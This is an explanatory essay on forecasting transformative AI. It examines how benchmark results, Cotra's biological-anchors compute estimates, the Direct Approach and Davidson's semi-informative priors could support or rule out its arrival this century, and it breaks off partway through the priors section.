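# Whether model-agnostic benchmarks can rule transformative AI in or out within a century

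## What it would take to rule transformative AI in or out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody is known to have built it, and people who study it disagree about whether it will arrive within a few years, later this century, or only after 2100. Because forecasters have no past case to learn from, they use measures such as the amount of computing that goes into AI systems, the record of earlier research efforts, growth statistics, exams and puzzles, and the length of the jobs that AI systems can finish unaided. Many of these are model-agnostic benchmarks, meaning that forecasters can apply them without assuming a particular AI system or route to advanced AI.

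Ruling out transformative AI by a given date means showing that its arrival by then is improbable enough to disregard. This is a matter of degree and doesn't require logical disproof. Ruling it in means showing that it will probably arrive by then, not just that it could.

### Which transition, and how large

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition and then added a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

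- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of employing people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry might be.

Karnofsky left open what such a system would be like. It might lack many human abilities but be transformative because it is very good at a few tasks, such as reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. It therefore need not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, though AGI would probably count as transformative.

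He was stricter about scale. Open Philanthropy later published a short note because most people who came across the definition misread it, apparently thinking it meant the "fourth industrial revolution" of policy discussions, a much smaller change. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term more loosely, for a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

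In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky focused on what he called PASTA (a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Because this definition concerns what machines can do, someone could in principle test whether a system meets it in a laboratory, before the economy had changed at all.

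Economic work tends to define transformative AI by a growth rate instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra set the threshold at AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year. The figure is based on an analogy with an earlier tenfold acceleration, from growth of about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. Applied to the present rate of 2 to 3%, the same acceleration gives 20 to 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets the threshold at 30% and requires output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by that margin, so a rebound from a crash does not qualify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and treats growth of 20 to 30% as a possible consequence.

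The same evidence can settle the question under one of these definitions but not under another. A year of 3% growth shows that the world has not crossed the growth threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that no company has a system that could automate research. A machine that cannot lay bricks fails the standard of "every economically valuable task", but PASTA may not require bricklaying.

Capability also doesn't turn into growth automatically. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a 2025 conference at which economists had to assume very capable AI and work out the consequences. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Two others, Coyle and Poquiz, argued that output statistics miss much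 of what AI does, such as providing services with no price. So capable AI could exist for some time without showing up in growth figures.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field's methods for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. (The review discloses that language models drafted most of its prose, under human direction and checking.) The survey's median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time deployment takes and partly to how respondents react to wording. Wording probably explains much of it, because an earlier edition of the survey described full automation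 in terms of what machines *could be built* to do and didn't mention adoption.

They also separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capable system exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people use it widely, and later its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. In American manufacturing, productivity gains followed the first use of electricity by two to four decades. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The date of a transition is also hard to define. Open Philanthropy suggests that developments up to 1810 may already have guaranteed the industrial revolution's eventual effects, most of which came later.

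### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

"Model-agnostic" in the practical sense describes a test that any AI system can take, such as a written exam, where the examiner needs only the answers and not how the system produced them. The word in the theoretical sense describes a forecast that does not depend on any view of how people will eventually build advanced AI. Karnofsky gives an example, from a report on base rates, of someone who went into isolation on the day AI research began and has since heard only how many years people have been trying, how much they have invested, and whether they have succeeded. This person's forecast for the coming decades would not depend on any belief about neural networks or rival approaches.

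A measure can apply to any kind of AI system and still assume a particular path to transformative AI. Any system that can read and answer questions can take MMLU, an exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, but using it to judge the distance to transformative AI assumes that broad academic knowledge lies on the way there. The isolated forecaster makes no such assumption, but ignores nearly everything that AI systems have learned to do. Compute milestones fall somewhere in between. Anyone can estimate the number of arithmetic operations behind a training run, whatever the design of the system, but Sarma and colleagues judge the step from a brain's worth of computing to AGI to be an assumption that nobody has demonstrated.

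The practical sense of "model-agnostic" matters more for a forecast about next year, because the systems in question exist or soon will. A forecast to 2100 has to hold despite changes in method that nobody can foresee, so it helps a good deal if the benchmark doesn't depend on today's methods.

### What a pass or a failure does to a probability

Suppose transformative AI requires a certain ability. If the best systems lack it, transformative AI has not been built. If they have it, that removes one obstacle, but others may remain.

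Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. A forecaster gives a 10% probability to transformative AI arriving in the near future, and she has a test for an ability that she believes necessary. If arrival is near, she thinks, today's best system passes with probability 0.98; the missing 0.02 allows for a badly run test or a late breakthrough. If arrival is not near, the system passes with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives her new probability:

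- After a pass: (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.098 / 0.548, or about 18%.
- After a failure: (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.002 / 0.452, or about 0.4%.

The likelihood ratio expresses the same thing without the prior. It is the probability of the result if arrival is near, divided by its probability if arrival is not near. The ratio is about 2 for a pass and 1/25 for a failure.

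A pass could be strong evidence that transformative AI is near. If systems passed only 5% of the time when it was not near, a pass would raise the probability that it is near from 10% to about 69%. But such a test would have to measure something close to sufficient for transformative AI, and people have a poor record of guessing what that is. Computers were playing superhuman chess by 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats.

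Passing several weak tests can provide as much evidence as passing one strong test if the weak tests are independent. Passing three independent tests of the original kind would raise a 10% probability of transformative AI to about 46%. But real tests are seldom independent, because a single advance in training can raise scores on many of them at once. When that happens, the second and third passes add little evidence to the first.

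How much a failure should lower the forecaster's probability depends on whether transformative AI actually requires the ability being tested. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it does, and that if it doesn't, systems pass half the time whether or not arrival is near. The probability of a pass if arrival is near then drops from 0.98 to 0.74, and a failure lowers her probability of near arrival only from 10% to about 5.5%. Even a one-in-ten doubt that the ability is necessary leaves her at about 1.5% after a failure, more than three times the 0.4% she would reach with no doubt.

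Such doubts are reasonable under Karnofsky's definition, which admits systems with large gaps in their abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe a related difficulty for AGI: a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A stricter definition removes the doubt. If transformative AI must do every economically valuable task, one clear failure on any such task is enough to rule it out. But that failure rules out only the most demanding version of transformative AI, and a narrower system that automates research could still arrive.

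The 0.98 has to be a judgement about how necessary passing the test is for transformative AI. Transformative AI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often systems passed a given test shortly beforehand. The 0.5 has more evidence behind it, because AI systems have passed a growing number of tests without a transformation following, although a recent pass may yet turn out to have come just before one.

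### Saturation and floor effects

A test gives information only over part of its range. It is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them, as has happened with MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. Once every leading system passes, a pass is nearly certain whether or not transformative AI is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and another pass gives almost no evidence either way.

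High scores can also mislead before that point if a system has seen the questions during training. In one experiment the review cites, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions before. Such contamination makes a pass more likely even if transformative AI is far away, so a pass is weaker evidence that it is near.

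A floor effect is the corresponding problem at the bottom of the scale. The test is so hard, or the scoring so strict, that weak and middling systems all score close to zero, and real improvement barely changes their scores. In a hypothetical ten-step task, a system gets credit only if every step is right. A system that gets each step right half the time completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Someone who saw only the final scores would report a long period of no progress followed by a sudden leap.

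There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. When the scoring gave credit for the probability a model placed on the right answer, instead of only marking answers right or wrong, the improvement was smooth. A model that scores near zero may therefore still succeed later, and its score is a poor guide to how far it has to go, especially because capability has no natural unit for measuring that distance.

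### "Not yet", "not within a few years", "not this century"

People often conflate these three claims, though they need different evidence. "Not yet" is a claim about existing systems, and one failure on a test that any transformative AI must pass is enough to support it, provided the testers had access to the best system. They may not have that access if a capable system first exists only inside the company that made it.

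To rule out transformative AI within a few years, a forecaster has to show that the gap between current scores and the required level is wide compared with the speed at which developers close such gaps. GPT-3 scored 43% on MMLU, and anyone who took that to mean near-expert scores were decades away was proved wrong within three years. A single low score therefore helps little, and a benchmark with a long, regular trend is more useful.

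To rule out transformative AI this century, an argument has to cover every method that anyone might try before 2100, including methods nobody has thought of yet. An argument that language models will never reason reliably, even if correct, does not rule out other designs. Past failure does not rule them out either. Karnofsky points out that thousands of years of failed effort would imply low odds for the coming decades, but AI research dates only from the 1950s, so the coming decades may contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

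Transformative AI can arrive this century if just one route to it works in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five independent routes, each with a 15% chance of success by 2100. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, so transformative AI would probably arrive this century. To be 95% sure that none will succeed, a forecaster would have to give each route only about a 1% chance. But assuming independence can overstate the chance of success, because the routes may share an obstacle, such as a lack of chips or a lasting ban on research. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance that any succeeds would be only 15%.

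A benchmark that could support "not this century" would have to detect an obstacle common to every route, or the absence of something that every route must produce. Economic growth is the leading candidate. Davidson argues that strong grounds for expecting world output to grow by about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and with it transformative AI in Cotra's sense. He looked for such grounds in economics and did not find them. The economist William Nordhaus was more sceptical. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he concluded from a set of economic indicators that growth of 20% a year is a century or more away. Even if Nordhaus is right, his conclusion applies to PASTA only if automated science would raise growth that far. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys recent growth models and finds that their output paths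 after AGI depend heavily on their assumptions.

Forecasts more favorable to transformative AI this century are modest too. Karnofsky put the probability of something close enough to PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, so he could think it likely this century and still doubt that it was imminent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century, but warns against high confidence because the models are being applied outside the conditions in which they have been seen to work. Even odds don't rule the possibility in or out. A benchmark may still be useful if it only narrows the range of plausible dates, which is why Karnofsky distinguishes bounding a timeline from pinpointing it.

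## Compute milestones taken from brains and evolution

The most influential attempt to forecast from computing power when transformative AI might arrive is Ajeya Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra used human brains and their evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then estimated when a company or government could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, says her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, though other things could also hold AI back.

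She measures compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. For scale, OpenAI used roughly 10²³ FLOPs to train GPT-3 in 2020.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started by estimating the brain's computing speed. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If one firing is equivalent to about one FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The uncertainty is large. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, Scott Alexander (2022) notes that Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

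She then multiplied by ten, because she thought AI designs of 2020 used computation less efficiently than the brain, and arrived at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. She estimated that inefficiency partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422* (2026), objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

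Running such a model was already possible in 2020, when a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Training it costs far more, because a neural network learns from an enormous number of examples. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

A subjective second is the computation the model does in one second of thinking at human speed. The number of examples scales as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) to the power of about 0.8. She assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for a model of this size.

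The middle quantity, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how long a model has to work before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets this signal immediately, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for years. But a long task does not always require long training examples, since a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay one sentence at a time. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she worked out three versions, with median horizons of 32 seconds, almost nine hours and one year. The shortest gives about 10³¹ FLOP, which implies some 3 × 10¹³ examples.

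Cotra's other three anchors rely more directly on biology. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, roughly the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. For the genome anchor, she set the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA, and assumed horizons of a year or more. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, because networks at the time performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step and a genome-like design would need to perform millions.

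Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by all animal nervous systems since neurons appeared. She assumed 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution and 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system about the size of a nematode worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
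|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes of human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
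| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ FLOP because Cotra discounted amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded. She weighted the anchors using her own judgement. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. She could see a case for 75% but not for 50% or less. Her estimate was high partly because AI had already done well with very little compute by evolution's standards. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP, less than the animal kingdom computes in a second.

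### From FLOP to dates

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run at the medium-horizon anchor would have cost around $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra assumed three trends would close the gap. Better hardware would halve the price of computation about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of national output.

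If hardware and algorithmic progress each halve the cost of meeting the medium-horizon anchor every 2.5 years, the cost falls by a factor of four in that time. It would drop from $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 to about $600 billion in 2044. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would reach that amount at about the same time, so by this rough estimate the anchor becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

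Across all the anchors and their wide uncertainties, Cotra's best guess was about an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than evolution did. She also published an aggressive version, with a median of around 2040, and a conservative one, with a median late in the century.

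Alexander tested how much the result depended on Cotra's choices. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But several of his changes pushed the date in opposite directions, so the test could not show how far it would move if one input alone were badly wrong.

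In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn entered his own values into the same model and found that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. So people who fully accepted the method could still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

### Karnofsky's reading: bounds on a date

Karnofsky defended the report while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one gigantic run of trial and error. He expected narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and become more general. Since Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, he did not treat its median as the most likely year. He used it to decide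 which probabilities a reasonable person could hold:

- By 2036, anywhere from 10% to 50%. Some of the cheaper anchors would be affordable, but the long-horizon one would not, and 15 years might be too short to build the right training tasks.
- By 2060, from 25% to 75%. The biggest training runs that one could imagine needing would probably be affordable, after four decades of work on everything else.
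- By 2100, from one third to 90%. Even as much computation as all of evolution would be within reach.

These limits are informed judgements rather than the output of a formula, and Cotra's calculations are one of the inputs. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics he would translate into a probability of 60 to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof.

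Both of them think the later bounds would still hold if people built AI differently. Suppose that by some year a developer could afford to train a transformative system by brute force. Transformative AI would come sooner if someone found a cheaper method first, and otherwise the developer could still use brute force. That year is therefore a soft upper bound, because transformative AI should be expected by then but isn't guaranteed. Cotra thought her model would probably overstate the chances of transformative AI in the very short term, when data and testing could lag behind hardware, and understate them by around 2075, when somebody would probably have found a different path.

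The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model amounts to an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. This dependence is a serious problem for the evolution anchor, because no one could afford that much compute without many more decades of cheaper hardware. It matters much less for the anchors that Cotra expected developers to reach by mid-century.

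### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected compute estimates based on brains and evolution in a 2021 dialogue. He argued that the compute a method requires is an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI only if the method works, and nobody had shown that training a brain-sized network would work. If such a network, trained with 10³⁴ FLOP, turned out to be a mediocre chatbot, transformative AI might need more than 10³⁴ FLOP.

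Yudkowsky compared Cotra with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, when he expected computers to match that power. Computers reached his estimate, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec could forecast hardware but not what people would be able to do with it. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to train one, without solving that problem.

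Her inputs might also be irrelevant to the system that succeeds. The number of parameters and the number of examples needed for each one describe a particular kind of neural network, but the first transformative design might include a large component that is not a neural network. The computation required also depends on how much its builders understand about intelligence, which a biological total does not measure. Wide error bars around that total do not fix the problem. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that ships keep getting bigger and that the moon travels through space, and concludes that people will reach space once they can build a ship as big as the moon.

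*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) traces the dispute to how much to trust rough estimates when unsure how the world works. A person can estimate the number of American car dealerships by guessing how often people buy cars and how long a sale takes, because everyone knows roughly how a dealership operates, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about transformative AI.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky agreed with Yudkowsky that the exact design of GPT-3 would probably not be enough. But he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially given decades to improve it, and he noted that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly ten years. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that the design would work tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version of it was probably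 true, though still tentative. He also conceded that someone who expects transformative AI soon on other grounds would find no reason in the report to change their mind.

So the bound is only as strong as one's confidence in brute force. Cotra's figure of 80% by 2100 includes her 90% confidence that one of the anchors is enough. If that confidence were 75%, with the relative weights unchanged, the figure would fall to about 67%. At 50% it would fall to about 44%, making transformative AI this century less likely than not unless another route added enough probability. Yudkowsky, however, expected AI sooner than Cotra did, by a route her model did not describe.

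#### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a 2020 report with a median forecast around 2050 fits "Platt's law", a half-serious rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. If the rule applies here, the date might reflect what forecasters are comfortable saying more than any calculation about brains.

Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not follow the rule closely and that people who used the report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also thought Moravec had done rather well, because most people in 1988 would have dismissed human-level AI altogether, and if such AI arrives between 2025 and 2060, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was closer than theirs. This defence assumes that human-level AI will arrive by about 2060, which is disputed. The pattern has also weakened since 2020, because the expected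 date has come closer instead of staying thirty years off. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

#### The forecast about GPT

Yudkowsky made one prediction that could be partly tested against later events. He expected the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to Cotra's human size and trained with 2021 techniques, to level off "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He wrote that it might behave as one would expect of a GPT-4, but not much better.

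Progress did not level off there. The real GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3 on MMLU, and later systems went well beyond it. By February 2026, Alexander writes, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. The scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, had mostly held, and no new paradigm had displaced deep learning. This counts against Yudkowsky's general expectation and in favour of Karnofsky's bet that something close to GPT could still improve a great deal.

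The narrow prediction remains untested because nobody has trained a model of the size Cotra described. Besides enlarging GPT-3, developers added reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scored, and from about 2024 they let models use more computation on each question before answering. It is hard to say how capable models would have become through scale alone.

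### A second upper bound: the Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating an upper bound on the computation needed for transformative AI without relying on brains or evolution. Their "Direct Approach" starts from the scaling laws for language models. As developers use more computation, a model's predictions of human text get closer to the best possible predictions. The remaining gap determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's.

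Suppose the gap is 0.001 nats per token, where a token is a word or part of a word and a nat is a unit of information. To become ten times more confident that a machine wrote the text, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of evidence, which takes about 2,300 tokens, or a few pages. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of that, the judge needs ten times as much text. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that once a model can write something as long as a scientific paper without the judge detecting that a machine wrote it, the model can do the work of someone who writes such papers. They use the scaling laws to estimate how much training that would take, and adjust the estimate because human judges are less perceptive than an ideal one.

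The result is meant as an upper bound because a machine can be useful long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's, and because developers may find a method that needs less compute. But the calculation extrapolates scaling laws far beyond the range where they have been measured. It also assumes that text captures the work behind it. A published paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and lab work, and a model could write a convincing paper about an experiment that nobody ran.

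The Direct Approach avoids one weakness of Cotra's report because it needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because the bounds from both methods hold only if large networks keep improving as developers scale them up.

### What went wrong with the dates

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale and the growth in spending, and asks why her dates now look too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions, and those in a later model by Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

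Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumption amounts to an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. Epoch's figure is 200%, which means the computation needed halves roughly every eight months. Cotra extrapolated mainly from one study of image recognition and adjusted its result downward. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

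If the computation requirement halves every eight months and the assumptions about hardware prices and spending stay the same, rough arithmetic puts the medium-horizon anchor within an affordable range in about 2032 instead of 2044. Crox got a similar result from Davidson's model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. That model had a median of 2043, but with Epoch's numbers it gives about 2030.

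Faster progress doesn't affect Karnofsky's upper bound, because an anchor that becomes affordable early is still affordable in 2060. It does weaken his 50% cap on the probability for 2036, which he set partly because computation would still be scarce. On the newer figures, it would be much less scarce. According to Alexander, Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026. Anyone who used the model to rule out transformative AI before the mid-2030s was relying on the input she had studied least. The newer figures still don't show that transformative AI will arrive around 2030, since the requirement is as uncertain as it was in 2020.

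In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a probability of about 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had come to think that a system able to automate AI research might be enough to set off the transition, and that training on programming, where feedback comes quickly, might produce such a system. This made the short-horizon anchor more plausible to her.

### What passing an anchor excludes

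Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their models, so comparisons with the anchors depend on outside estimates. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training computation grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it would reach 2 × 10²⁶ by 2026, which is the same order of magnitude. Both figures are well above the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime and below every median in Cotra's table.

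Her table assumes 2020 methods, but a FLOP now achieves more. If efficiency has tripled every year, these runs correspond to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is ten times the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the short-horizon one. The medium-horizon anchor is some 300,000 times larger than these runs, and the evolution anchor is a trillion times larger. The conversion is crude because efficiency gains differ between tasks and nobody has measured them on a transformative one.

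Cotra had already made a calculation of this kind, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough in 2020, some company would have built a transformative system, or at least made a great deal of money from something close to it. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ to zero and applied a discount above that, which faded out at 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, 10% from the short-horizon anchor and very little from the others.

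Such a failure shows that this much computation was not enough with the methods people had tried, but it does not rule out a better method that needs less. Human children learn on 10²⁴ FLOP, with whatever head start evolution gave them, so some way of learning with that much computation exists. A large training run also tests an anchor only if the developer trains the model as the anchor describes. Using 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to train a model to predict the next word would barely test the medium-horizon anchor, which assumes training examples that last for hours.

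Alexander goes further and considers the shortest-horizon anchor already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. This seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes how soon a model gets feedback in training, and a model trained on short examples may be able to do much longer tasks. The anchor also remains untested, since no one has yet trained a model with the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP.

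Cotra's weights show roughly how much each failure would matter, assuming that each anchor is a single threshold and gets a fair test. Ruling out the lifetime anchor raises the probability that none of the anchors is enough from 10% to 10.5%, and ruling out the short-horizon anchor as well raises it to about 13%. If developers passed every anchor up to the long-horizon one without producing transformative AI, only evolution and "none of these" would remain, at even odds, and there would be much less reason to think that more computation would produce it.

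## Estimates from how long AI research has taken so far

Researchers have been trying to build machines with human-level intelligence since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Forecasters can use the history of this research if they doubt that anyone can derive a date from brains and computing power, as Cotra tried to do with biological anchors. Tom Davidson treated each year since 1956 as a failed attempt and calculated how likely the next attempts are to succeed. Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had come and assumed the pace would continue.

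### Counting years as failures

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) introduced the isolated forecaster who hears only about inputs and failures. Davidson was forecasting AGI, and his definition also requires that it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun rises each day with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, the chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if they had already seen two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, each observation is a year in which researchers failed to build it. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the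 chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson thought this was much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. It falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

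He therefore kept Laplace's one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but added many more imaginary failures. If there are b of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1/(b + 1). After n real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the chance for the year after that is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula:

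chance of success within m more years = m / (b + n + m)

Davidson's central estimate for the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/300, so b is 299. Counting from 2020:

- By 2036: 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%.
- By 2100: 80 / (299 + 64 + 80) = 80/443, or about 18%.

He favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. The formula gives these results across that range, with Laplace's rule for comparison:

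| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The 64 real failures change the estimate surprisingly little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lower the chance of success in the next year only to 1/364. Decades of failure alone therefore can't justify putting the chance of AGI this century below 5%. On this formula, that requires a first-trial probability below about 1 in 1,460, which means expecting in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than fourteen centuries. A chance above 50% by 2100 requires a first-trial probability above 1/17, which would have implied at least a 38% chance of success in the first ten years. Davidson similarly argues that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from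 a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. He illustrates the method with made-up data in which a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years. In that case, 20/(b + 20) should equal 1/4, so b is 60 and the first-trial probability is 1/61.

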